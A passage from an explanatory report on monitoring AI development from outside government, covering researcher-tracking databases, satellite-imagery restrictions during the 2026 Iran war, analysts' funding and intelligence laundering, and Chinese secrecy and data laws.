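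Chinese names are especially hard to track because many that differ in Chinese characters are identical in the Latin alphabet. Zhao and Chen found three unrelated sets of institutions under the name "Zhang, Zhiguo", probably belonging to three people. Their study covered journals, and AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, so the error rates for AI may be different. But OpenAlex users have noticed the problem too. In the online discussion *Significant errors in author information*, one participant told another whose project depended on author records that the team was "right not to trust the data".

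LinkedIn users write their own profiles, which avoids most confusion between people with the same name, but the data leaves out anyone without a profile. OECD's *LinkedIn data* normally includes a country only if LinkedIn covers at least 40 percent of its workforce. It makes an exception for India because of its growing importance in the world economy, and warns that the data there may be incomplete. LinkedIn has also shut down its service in mainland China.

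These datasets miss some groups of people more than others. MacroPolo left out some authors at Chinese institutions because it couldn't find where they had studied. Engineers at companies that publish little may never appear in a sample, and they include many of the people who build frontier models.

### When researchers stop publishing

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for papers on nuclear fission and found that British, American and German scientists had published nothing on it for two years. According to the Linda Hall Library, he wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right about the Americans and the British. Germany had a uranium project too, but its army had concluded early that year that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that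 the subject had become sensitive, but not how far anyone had got. Soviet intelligence then confirmed the Western project, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

Scientists can also stop publishing without a government telling them to. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how a group of physicists tried in the spring of 1939 to persuade colleagues to withhold their work on chain reactions from publication, before Britain or the United States had a bomb project.

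AI researchers have many ordinary reasons to stop publishing, such as joining a secretive company, starting their own, becoming managers or changing fields. Of the 100 people Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 41 were working for American companies by 2025. Suppose there are 20,000 researchers worth watching, 10 percent of them stop publishing in a given year for ordinary reasons, and a secret project recruits 200 of the 20,000, who all stop as well. Allowing for overlap, about 2,180 people then stop publishing, and only 9 percent of them are in the project.

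It is a stronger signal when a whole team stops publishing than when one person does. If a dozen co-authors stopped within a few months of each other and none of them turned up at a known employer, an analyst would have good reason to check whether their institute had been buying chips or constructing new facilities. The researchers might still have founded a company they haven't announced. A state that knew outsiders were counting papers could have its researchers keep publishing minor ones, or could recruit people who had never published.

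Scher expects literature monitoring, which the IAEA already does for nuclear research, to work mainly against people who break a research ban openly. He thinks covert AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programs. He also expects AI systems to do much more of the research themselves, perhaps all of it by the time a treaty takes effect, which would leave fewer researchers whose disappearance could be noticed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes going beyond counting papers to monitor where researchers work and interview them.

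### What happens to the people on the list

Scientists often work in several countries, but officials can treat this as a sign of disloyalty. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in November 2018, was supposed to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. Many of its cases against academics instead accused them of failing to disclose Chinese jobs or grants. Prosecutors charged Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, with hiding his ties to a Beijing university from NASA. An FBI agent testified that his investigation had started with an online search and a machine translation of a Chinese document. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu.

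That December, MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants in the initiative's cases and found that nearly 90 percent were of Chinese heritage. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Its head of national security said he had seen no sign that prejudice drove the prosecutions, but acknowledged that the initiative had given people the impression of bias. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

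Talent studies did not cause these prosecutions, most of which had nothing to do with AI. But a database like OpenAlex can appear to reveal an undisclosed foreign affiliation, and a record that mistakenly combines two researchers can show one that doesn't exist. The pressure on researchers has continued since the initiative ended. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions.

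Researchers in China face suspicion from their own government. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Officials could use a public list of DeepSeek authors with American ties, including ties listed by mistake, to decide whose travel to restrict.

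Recruiters can use the same lists. China's Qiming Plan offers returning scientists more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year, plus research grants and help with housing. A generous job offer does no harm in itself, but an approach from an intelligence service might, especially if the researcher has family in that service's country. Publishing researchers' names and workplaces also makes it easier for strangers to harass them.

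Assassins killed several nuclear scientists in Iran between 2010 and 2012, and Israel killed more than a dozen in June 2025. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who was shot dead in 2020, and Fereydoon Abbasi, who died in the 2025 attacks, had both been on a United Nations sanctions list since 2007. Israel has its own intelligence, so it presumably did not need the list to find them. AI researchers could face a similar danger if a government came to see their work as a comparable threat.

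### What privacy law allows

European Union law still protects personal data after somebody has posted it online. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an analyst needs a legal ground for collecting it, usually a "legitimate interest" that the AI researcher's interests do not outweigh. The analyst must normally tell people within a month that they are in the dataset, unless that would take disproportionate effort. People can object to the use of their data. The GDPR covers organizations based in the EU wherever the people they study live, and outside organizations that monitor people's behavior inside the EU. National laws make different exceptions for journalism and academic work.

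Data about ethnic origin has stricter protection. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the stricter rules also cover information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. Guessing ethnicity from a surname would probably fall under these rules, while recording the country of a first degree might not. That year Belgium's data protection authority fined a research group, EU DisinfoLab, €2,700 over a study of political posts on Twitter. Among other objections, the authority said the group had put raw data online linking identifiable accounts to political leanings.

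American law is much more permissive. There is no general federal privacy law, and the First Amendment protects most publication of true, lawfully obtained information. California's privacy act exempts publicly available information and generally does not apply to nonprofits. The company hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees would quit. In 2022 an appeals court held that this probably did not violate the federal law against hacking, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms of use. Firms that sell dossiers to employers for hiring decisions must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people dispute errors.

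### Totals or names

Most policy questions about AI talent can be answered with totals. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) used them to estimate the effect of visa bans. It calculated that if every researcher of Chinese origin had to leave the United States and returned to China, the United States would lose 29 percent of its top-tier AI researchers and its lead over China would shrink by two-thirds. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), from the European think tank Interface, maps the movement of AI workers worldwide between April 2024 and September 2025. A few errors about individual careers make little difference to such figures, but an error in a file on one person could lead to that person being denied a visa.

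Other researchers can check a list of names, and the list can reveal that a particular team has disappeared, which totals cannot. Inspectors enforcing a research ban would also need names to know whom to interview. But checking does not always require publishing names. Zegart and Johnston's list of institutions was enough to make the hospitals stand out, which the total of 49 authors with American ties alone would not have done.

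Their study also names the 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers and traces many individual careers. It describes returning to China as a transfer of knowledge, while acknowledging that affiliations reveal little about anyone's intentions. Those researchers chose to sign the papers but, unlike an informant who decides to take a risk, had no say in being used as evidence in an argument about national rivalry. Sheehan and Zhuang were able to answer their question by reporting totals for their 100 researchers, and named only Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI and is already a public figure.

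If a treaty required files on named researchers, an inspectorate could keep them confidential. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee interviews to guard against misconduct. That would protect researchers from foreign inspectors, but not from a home government running a secret project itself.

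## Dependence on governments for images, money and tips

Analysts outside government may still depend on it. Many of the sharpest satellite images come from companies that need a government license and have governments among their biggest customers. Research institutes take government grants, and intelligence services sometimes give outsiders leads. A state can use any of these ties to influence what the public learns, even if every analyst measures honestly.

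### Shutter control

The United States has required a license for every American commercial imaging satellite since 1992, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* investigation. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of the Commerce Department, issues the licenses. They provide for shutter control, a government's legal power to make licensed satellite companies stop collecting or releasing images of a place. American courts rarely let the government stop a newspaper from publishing something, but a shutter-control order largely avoids that protection because it goes to a satellite company instead.

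As of May 2026, the government had never formally used this power. In October 2001, it instead bought pictures of Afghanistan to keep them off the market. Only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, could photograph the country in high resolution, and the Pentagon paid its owner about $1.9 million a month for all the images the satellite could take there. The company lost no income, and journalists had no government order to challenge in court.

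Such a purchase would be much harder now. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land every day. Companies in Europe and Asia also sell sharp pictures. The Commerce Department acknowledged this competition when it rewrote the licensing rules in 2020. It exempted satellites whose images are no better than those available from foreign companies, and it promised that any order would cover the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". In 2026 the government made a request rather than issuing an order, so the promise did not apply.

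### What the pictures of the Iran war showed

On February 28, 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. Outside investigators could not get to the site. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how teams at the *New York Times*, the BBC, the investigative group Bellingcat and other organizations worked out what had happened. Satellite images showed that a precision weapon had hit the school, which stood beside a military base. Videos showed that the missile was a Tomahawk, so the teams concluded that the United States had probably fired it. Neither the images nor the videos would have been enough alone, since a satellite image of a crater does not show who fired the missile.

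President Trump denied that the United States was involved. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said, "Open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." By April 6, many news organizations had reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible. Hegseth continued to say publicly that the investigation was not finished.

Satellite pictures also revealed American losses. On March 2, before the Pentagon had given details of the attack, CNN published an image of a smoking operations center in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The *New York Times* followed a day later with a preliminary list of damage to US military sites across the Gulf. Many of these reports used pictures from Planet, which then began to withhold its pictures.

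| Announced | What Planet withheld | Area |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | New images, for 96 hours | Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran |
| March 9 or 11 | New images, for 14 days | The same area, plus Iran and nearby allied bases |
| April 4 | Images taken since March 9, indefinitely | Iran and the surrounding conflict region |

Planet did not say whether US officials had asked for the first delay, according to AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026). It said the second was meant to stop adversaries from using its images for "tactical leverage", according to Reuters reporters Bryan-Low and Roulette, who date that notice to March 9 (CJR gives March 11). In April, Planet said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to voluntarily withhold images of the region. It would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or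 in the public interest.

Vantor, the other large American supplier, formerly called Maxar, by contrast told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, according to Shakil (2026), *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. But Vantor already limited who could order new pictures, or buy old ones, of places where American and allied forces were operating. It says it makes these decisions independently, according to Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). A reporter would have had trouble getting a picture of a damaged base from either company.

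Satellite companies had restricted images before 2026. During the war in Gaza, Planet delayed images by 30 days, and in 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with several unnamed satellite companies to limit pictures of its territory. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the 2026 restrictions were usual practice, except that the public knew about them. But they covered a larger area for longer than any earlier restrictions.

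### Whether two weeks would have been enough

Planet's customers normally get new pictures almost immediately, and US officials feared that Iran would use them to target American forces. CJR found no evidence that Iran had done so, and Iran had other suppliers of images. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center, the group that found the missile silos near Yumen, agreed that adversaries should not get targeting information from commercial images, but he thought a two-week delay already prevented that. He guessed that the government had imposed the indefinite hold because earlier pictures had embarrassed it.

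Lair's argument works well for ships, aircraft and troops, which will probably have moved within two weeks. It works less well for radar stations and fuel depots, which stay in place, because an attacker would still want to know which ones it had missed. So the government had some military reason to withhold pictures of its bases for longer. That reason does not apply to a bombed school in Iran, or to Gaza and Lebanon, which the restrictions later covered. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, notes that the restricted areas include some where US forces are not officially stationed.

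Planet announced its first delay four days after CNN published the picture from Kuwait. Iran was also attacking bases in the Gulf that week, so the timing does not show whether embarrassment was the motive.

Even a two-week delay makes an investigation harder. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, said the delay mainly limits how certain his team can be at first, so it has to qualify its findings until it can see the site. Another investigator, Benjamin Strick, considers the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike the most important, because people are still arguing about what happened. If a government's version is the only one available during those days, a correction two weeks later may get much less attention.

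### Finding other pictures

Reporters turned to foreign companies. Airbus, in France, charged in the low hundreds of dollars per image, and resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany offered images from other satellites. Energy traders, insurers and shipping firms also needed replacements. SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* describes the new business this demand brought to European firms.

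Others used free data. Bellingcat had a tool for mapping damage with radar from the European satellite Sentinel-1, which works at night and through cloud because it records the echoes of its own radio pulses. For *New Lines Magazine*, Chris Osieck and colleagues investigated Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran by combining weather satellite data on smoke and wind with videos from social media. These methods take more work than looking at a sharp photograph, and they show less. Sentinel-2, for example, can show that a large building has burned down but not what kind of weapon hit it.

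*The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the *Washington Post* used satellite images released by Iran to assess the damage from Iranian strikes. Iran said the images showed more than a hundred successful strikes on sites belonging to the United States and its partners. Reporters found 128 images published by Iranian state-affiliated media, checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images, and also compared the Iranian images with the latest high-resolution ones available from Planet. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iran had damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged.

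The *Post*'s checks make the count credible, but Iran had chosen most of the evidence. The images are good evidence of damage but not of how accurate Iran's missiles were, because Iran had every reason to publish its hits and leave out its misses. The reporters also searched older Planet pictures and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's images did not show. Iran's images were more valuable to American newspapers because the US government had withheld American ones.

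The United States can influence the release of European images too. On May 26 it asked the European Union to delay releasing Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours, and in July the EU agreed. Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) described this as a delay on images of the Gulf. The legal text, the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), covers only roughly 100,000 square kilometers of open sea, where ships may be in danger but there are no schools or data centers. The EU published its reasons, the exact area and the length of the delay, which is much more information than Planet's customers received, but it did not set an end date.

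The EU may also have acted less openly. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* compares two versions of one Sentinel-2 image, seen on a public website 48 hours apart. It suggests that the first showed ships in the wrong positions to make attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement harder. A European Commission spokesperson replied that images of the area were still accessible.

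### Access in December 2026

Planet relaxed its restrictions in early July. It restored pictures of nearly 800 places in Iran, according to a BBC report summarized in InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026). The BBC used the pictures to assess damage around Isfahan and Bushehr. *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), from the trade publication SatNews, also reported the change and called the restrictions a "multi-month embargo". The United States resumed its attacks on Iran a few days after the change, on July 7.

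None of the later reports gives a date when Planet tightened its restrictions again, and it may never have lifted them for places outside Iran. But it kept releasing some pictures, including one of a Saudi airport on September 18 and one of a leaking oil tanker off Oman on July 19, which Cartier and Saul (2026) used in *Oil spill from shadow fleet tanker spreading off Oman, satellite images show*.

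By late November the restrictions were in force. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet was limiting pictures of the Middle East, including Gaza and southern Lebanon, at the US government's request. On December 2, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that American companies in general were restricting access. As of early December 2026, someone may be able to get a recent, sharp picture of the region from an American company, but cannot count on it.

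The rules may become stricter. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, especially the companies that regularly supply the government. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, objected that China could easily provide pictures of the same places.

The wartime restrictions also affect people who monitor AI, because the Gulf states are building large data centers and Planet's holds covered those states from the beginning. In the spring of 2026, an analyst trying to repeat the Federation of American Scientists' study of the Ajman data center could have used free European satellite images to watch the ground being cleared, but would have needed a foreign supplier, or Planet's permission, to check the steelwork.

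### Who pays the image companies

Ollie Ballinger, a lecturer who uses satellite images to study conflicts, says in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) that companies agree to voluntary requests that lose them customers because the US government is their biggest customer. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, signed ten-year contracts worth up to $3.24 billion with Maxar and about $1 billion with BlackSky, a smaller company. Planet won a contract in the same program. CJR reports that defense and intelligence is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and grew by more than 50 percent last year.

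Planet also sells to other governments. Germany's Interior Ministry has bought exclusive use of some of its satellite capacity, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026). This makes Planet somewhat less dependent on Washington without reducing its overall dependence on governments.

Planet and BlackSky are listed on the stock market, so they have to tell investors how much of their income comes from government work. Vantor has been privately owned since 2023 and does not have to publish comparable accounts. Newspaper readers learn even less, because photo credits name the company that took the picture but not its main customers.

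The money gives Planet a strong reason to cooperate, but it isn't the only one. The US government also licenses Planet's satellites and could issue an order if Planet refused a request. The company's managers may also not have wanted to help Iran kill American soldiers. Nobody outside Planet can tell how much each of these reasons mattered. Bill Greer, who used to work for Maxar, is trying to remove the financial pressure. His nonprofit, Common Space, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid groups, take no money that would tie it to a government, and base itself outside US control. It still has to raise the money to do this.

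### Who pays the analysts

In 2025 the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors a less military foreign policy, added up five years of donations to the 50 leading American think tanks. It found at least $1.49 billion from the US government, nearly all of it for RAND, more than $110 million from foreign governments, and almost $35 million from Pentagon contractors. The true totals are higher, because 18 of the 50 disclosed nothing about their donors. CNAS, which published the 2025 estimate of chip smuggling, does list its donors by donation range, and they include defense contractors.

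Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has mattered more to research on AI than most governments. It started Georgetown's CSET with $55 million and has been a major funder of Epoch AI, partly because it regards advanced AI as dangerous. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. A skeptic could therefore suspect Epoch of exaggerating AI's growth to raise alarm or to please investors.

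Epoch made a serious mistake about disclosure in late 2024, when it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems. Its contract prevented it from saying so until OpenAI announced its new o3 model that December. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch acknowledged that it should have insisted on telling them.

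The money did not visibly change Epoch's results, though. OpenAI had said that o3 could solve more than 25 percent of the problems. Epoch tested the public version in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10 percent. The figures could both be right, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power. But an institute trying to please its customer would probably not have been so quick to publish the lower figure.

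The best evidence that funding can affect conclusions comes from medicine. A 2017 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical research, found that studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely to reach favorable conclusions if the manufacturer had sponsored them. The usual measures of a study's quality did not explain the difference. No comparable review of satellite analysts seems to exist. Few people check these analysts' work, although it may be easier to check than a drug trial because anyone can buy the same picture and count the same cooling towers.

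Funding has a clearer effect on which places analysts study. In 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), with money from the US State Department, mapped more than 380 suspected detention sites in China's Xinjiang region. Chinese officials dismissed the work because of who had paid for it. That year reporters working with BuzzFeed News identified more than 260 fortified compounds in Xinjiang by a different method, starting from places that the Chinese company Baidu had blanked out on its online maps. Some of their funding also came indirectly from the US government, through the Open Technology Fund. Anyone with the coordinates can see the compounds, so the funding is a poor reason to doubt that they exist.

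When the US government froze much of its foreign aid in early 2025, ASPI paused its research on China. The existing map was no less accurate, but the freeze affected whether anyone would update it. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian criticize this "selective gaze" in nuclear monitoring, and a reader cannot detect it by checking one finding at a time.

### How a secret becomes an independent finding

Intelligence laundering means passing secret or state-selected information through an outside analyst so that it appears to be an independent finding. An agency may want a fact made public without being seen as the source. If the agency published the fact, it might expose an agent or a sensor, or other countries might not believe it. So the agency chooses what to pass on, perhaps only a set of coordinates, and finds a plausible person to receive it. That person may know where the tip came from or may think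 it came from a helpful, well-informed stranger.

The recipient of a tip looks for public evidence, such as a commercial satellite image, and publishes it without mentioning the tip. Officials who could not have discussed the secret can then comment on the report.

Governments have used outsiders in this way. From 1948 to 1977 a secret unit of Britain's Foreign Office, the Information Research Department, supplied journalists with anti-communist material on the understanding that they would not reveal its origin. Much of the material was accurate, which made it easier to get published. Individual cases are hard to prove because the method works only if it stays secret.

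### Natanz

The best-known suspected case in nuclear monitoring began on August 14, 2002, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities near Natanz and Arak. The council is the political arm of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exile group that the United States then classified as a terrorist organization. The council described the Natanz site, not quite correctly, as a plant for making nuclear fuel.

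That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, published commercial satellite images of the site. The images showed large halls under construction, some underground. The institute concluded that Iran was probably building a plant to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, which can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and saw more than a hundred centrifuges already in place.

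All of that is documented, but the source of the exiles' information is not. The council credits its own network inside Iran. In 2006, Connie Bruck reported in the *New Yorker* that Shahriar Ahy, an adviser to the son of Iran's last shah, had told her the information came from a "friendly government", which had offered it to more than one opposition group because it did not want to be the public source. When she asked whether he meant Israel, he only smiled. Several books about Israeli intelligence have since made the same claim, but Israel has not confirmed it. Ahy belonged to a rival exile faction and had a reason to belittle the council's achievement.

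The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis has argued that American intelligence already knew about Natanz before the exiles announced it, which is compatible with either account of their source. The press conference may therefore have been news only to the public, much like the discovery of the silo fields in China.

### When the report comes back

A government tip published without its source can mislead the government that gave it, or one of its allies. Suppose an agency gives an address to a researcher, who publishes a satellite image of a suspicious building there. An analyst in another department, who doesn't know about the tip, now has a secret report and a public one that appear to confirm each other. Both rely on the same agency's information, and the public report adds only what the image shows, so if the agency was wrong about what happens in the building, both reports are wrong.

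Karber's figure of 3,000 Chinese warheads had returned to the United States by a similar route, though by accident. A government can also do this in public. On September 8, 2002, the *New York Times* reported, citing Bush administration officials, that Iraq had tried to buy aluminum tubes for centrifuges. Vice President Dick Cheney pointed to the story on television that morning. Viewers could easily have thought that reporters had confirmed the administration's belief, when the administration was their source. Experts at the US Energy Department had thought the tubes were more likely for rockets, and they turned out to be right.

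### Why a tip may still be worth having

People who accept such tips can reply that the source hardly matters if they can check the information. The Natanz case supports this view. Even if Israel supplied the location, the satellite images showed real halls and the inspectors saw real centrifuges. Refusing the tip because of its possible source would have left the plant hidden for longer.

Checking can also expose a bad tip. In February 2015 the same exile council announced that it had found another secret enrichment site, beneath a complex in Tehran. Its evidence included a photograph of a heavy door that supposedly protected the underground halls. Lewis and his colleagues found the same photograph on the website of an Iranian company that sells safes, which they could do without knowing who, if anyone, had told the exiles about the site.

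But this defense covers only the part of a tip that an outsider can test. In 2002, anyone could buy a picture showing that Iran was building something large at Natanz, but the exiles' mistaken description of the plant would have fitted that picture about as well as the correct one until specialists and then inspectors looked more closely. Similarly, if an official told a research group that a warehouse in Malaysia held smuggled chips, the group could confirm that the warehouse existed and perhaps check its power supply, but it would be relying on the official's word about the chips and should say so.

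Confirming a tip also does not reveal what the source left out. An official who wanted tighter export controls could give a think tank the addresses of five data centers in China and not mention five similar ones in a friendly country. Everything the think tank published about the Chinese sites could be correct, but its readers, and perhaps its own analysts, would still get a misleading picture of who was building what.

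## Chinese secrecy and data laws

The United States kept pictures of the Gulf from the public by asking satellite companies to withhold them. China relies more on laws that deter people from collecting information or sending it abroad. The five laws that matter most to investigators are not specifically about AI, but together they affect almost every method of outside monitoring except satellite photography.

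### Espionage without a spy agency

The National People's Congress' revised *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) took effect on July 1, 2023. Under it, a person can commit espionage without any connection to an intelligence service. Any overseas organization or individual commits espionage by stealing, spying out, or illegally buying or supplying state secrets, intelligence, or any "document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". The definition also covers people in China whom such an organization pays, or who collude with it. The 2014 version covered only state secrets and intelligence. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) points out that the new law doesn't define what relates to national security, so the authorities can decide.

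The law has no exemption for public material. Reading a company's public website is neither theft nor an illegal purchase, but if someone in Beijing emails a page from it to a foreign research institute, officials could accuse them of illegally providing it.

For espionage too minor to be a crime, the National People's Congress set a penalty of up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), or a larger fine if the person earned at least that much from it. An organization can be fined ten times as much. Serious cases fall under China's Criminal Law, which normally punishes supplying state secrets or intelligence to anyone abroad with five to ten years in prison, and allows life imprisonment or death in the most serious cases.

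That article of the Criminal Law still mentions only secrets and intelligence, so the broader 2023 wording mainly expands the lesser penalties and the power to investigate. In 2001 China's Supreme People's Court defined intelligence as information about national security that is not public, or that should not be public under the relevant rules. This definition gives some protection to people who use published material, unless a court decides that the rules barred its publication.

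The investigative powers may worry a researcher more than the fines. State security officers can inspect phones and computers, and people they question are not allowed to refuse to provide evidence. Officers can also stop any suspect, including a foreigner, from leaving China. The Ministry of State Security can deport foreigners and ban them from returning for ten years, and its decision is final.

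### Secrets made from public facts

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) requires every citizen to guard state secrets, which can concern economic development or science and technology. When a leak is under investigation, the secrecy administration decides whether the information was a secret, according to the Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024). A suspect may therefore learn that the information was secret only after the alleged leak. Illegally obtaining a state secret can bring up to seven years in prison under the Criminal Law.

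Article 36 is about combining data, which is most of what an open-source analyst does. It requires the authorities to guard against leaks that arise when someone gathers and links data, and requires government bodies to protect data that become secret once combined. A table of the power contracts, tenders and company registrations for every data center in a province might be a state secret, even though each record might be harmless on its own. The article doesn't create an offense for private researchers, but it gives officials a reason to withdraw harmless records, and a researcher in China has no way to know when a spreadsheet has become a secret.

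The 2024 revision also mentions "work secrets", which Al Jazeera's *China broadens law on state secrets to include ‘work secrets’* describes as information that is not a state secret but could have adverse effects if leaked. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that this category mainly binds government bodies, not businesses or the public. The text supports that reading, but the category still gives officials another reason not to answer researchers' questions.

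### Data, personal files and maps

The other three laws are the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) and *Surveying and Mapping Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), and the Personal Information Protection Law (2021).

| Law | What it restricts | Who it covers | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law | Sending "important data" abroad, or giving foreign courts or police data stored in China without approval | Organizations and individuals in China | 10 million yuan for important data; 5 million for data given to foreign authorities |
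| Personal Information Protection Law | Using personal information without a legal basis, or exporting it without meeting set conditions | Anyone handling it in China, and anyone abroad who analyzes the behavior of people in China | 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 percent of a year's revenue |
| Surveying and Mapping Law | Measuring or recording the position, size and shape of objects on the ground | Everyone in China; foreigners need official approval and a Chinese partner | 1 million yuan for foreigners, who may also face expulsion |

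Under the Data Security Law, a Chinese cloud company would need Beijing's permission to show its records to American officers investigating smuggled chips. The law's term "important data" was so vague that companies were nervous about sending anything abroad. Regulators eased the rules in March 2024, allowing companies to treat data as unimportant for export purposes unless officials have said otherwise.

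The Personal Information Protection Law allows reasonable use of information that people have made public, as well as news reporting in the public interest. But it also covers organizations abroad that analyze the behavior of people in China, and a foreign think tank that traces the careers of DeepSeek's researchers may well be doing that. A fine would be hard to collect abroad, so the more practical sanction is to blacklist the organization, which bars people in China from giving it personal information. Investigators faced risks even before this law existed. In 2014 a Shanghai court sentenced Peter Humphrey, a British corporate investigator, to two and a half years in prison for illegally buying personal records.

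The mapping law applies to activities on China's territory and in its airspace, so it does not stop a satellite from photographing the Huawei site at Horinger. A foreigner would probably need a permit to fly a drone over the site or measure its cooling towers from the road. A Chinese official said legislators chose the 1 million yuan fine to "intimidate", according to SHINE's *Mapping law fine meant to ‘intimidate’*.

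More recent changes have been modest. Regulations on network data took effect in January 2025 and added detail to the two 2021 laws. The most notable amendments in the National People's Congress's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) concern state support for AI. The Counterespionage Law's definition of espionage had not changed as of April 2026.

### Mintz and Capvision

In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for prospective investors and partners, and detained five Chinese employees. In July, Beijing's statistics bureau fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting surveys for foreign clients without approval. All five employees were free by March 2025.

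In May 2023, state television showed officers searching offices of Capvision, a consultancy that arranges paid conversations between its clients and specialists. The broadcast reported that an employee of a state-owned company had received six years in prison for passing on secrets in such consultations. Capvision promised to comply with national security rules and stayed in business. A foreign analyst trying to learn how many AI chips a Chinese factory produces might well have used such a service to find an engineer.

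Both raids took place before the revised Counterespionage Law took effect, and Mintz was fined under rules on statistics. An investigator who checked a plan against only the five laws could therefore underestimate the danger.

Another case is closer to tracing chips. China's Institute of Metal Research posted an account about the head of a Shenzhen consultancy, surnamed Li, whose firm audited supply chains for overseas companies. A foreign non-governmental organization hired the firm to look for forced labor in Xinjiang. The account presents this work as a threat to national security because the findings could support sanctions, and it faults Li for continuing after realizing this. Evidence that a Chinese company bought smuggled Nvidia servers could also lead to sanctions.

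### Databases that foreigners can no longer open

In September 2022 China's internet regulator asked Wind, the country's biggest financial data provider, to stop giving overseas customers information about companies' shareholders and owners. Wind complied, according to CNA's *China national security laws implications beyond borders*. Qichacha, a popular company-records service, also became unavailable to many users abroad. In spring 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic work, cut off foreign universities' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks, citing rules on data exports. Conference papers and dissertations are particularly useful for tracking AI researchers who have not yet published in English.

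Procurement records have also become harder to use. In 2022, researchers at CSET searched more than 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. In May 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that this kind of research had helped persuade Chinese officials to restrict foreign access to data. Notices that had been public later disappeared or stopped loading from abroad.

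The *Journal*'s explanation is plausible, because Chinese specialists have studied how American think tanks work. One Chinese study traced the citations in reports by the Project 2049 Institute and CNAS to find out where the two think tanks got their information on China's defense sector. Such citations let readers check claims, but they also show a government which records to remove. The study's stated aims were to help Chinese think tanks collect open-source information and to improve China's own secrecy.

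A record may disappear because a website broke or a company removed the page for commercial reasons, so its absence doesn't prove censorship. But Chinese internet companies must stop transmitting anything they believe leaks a state secret, report it and delete it on request, so a cautious company has good reason to remove too much.

### The ministry's warnings

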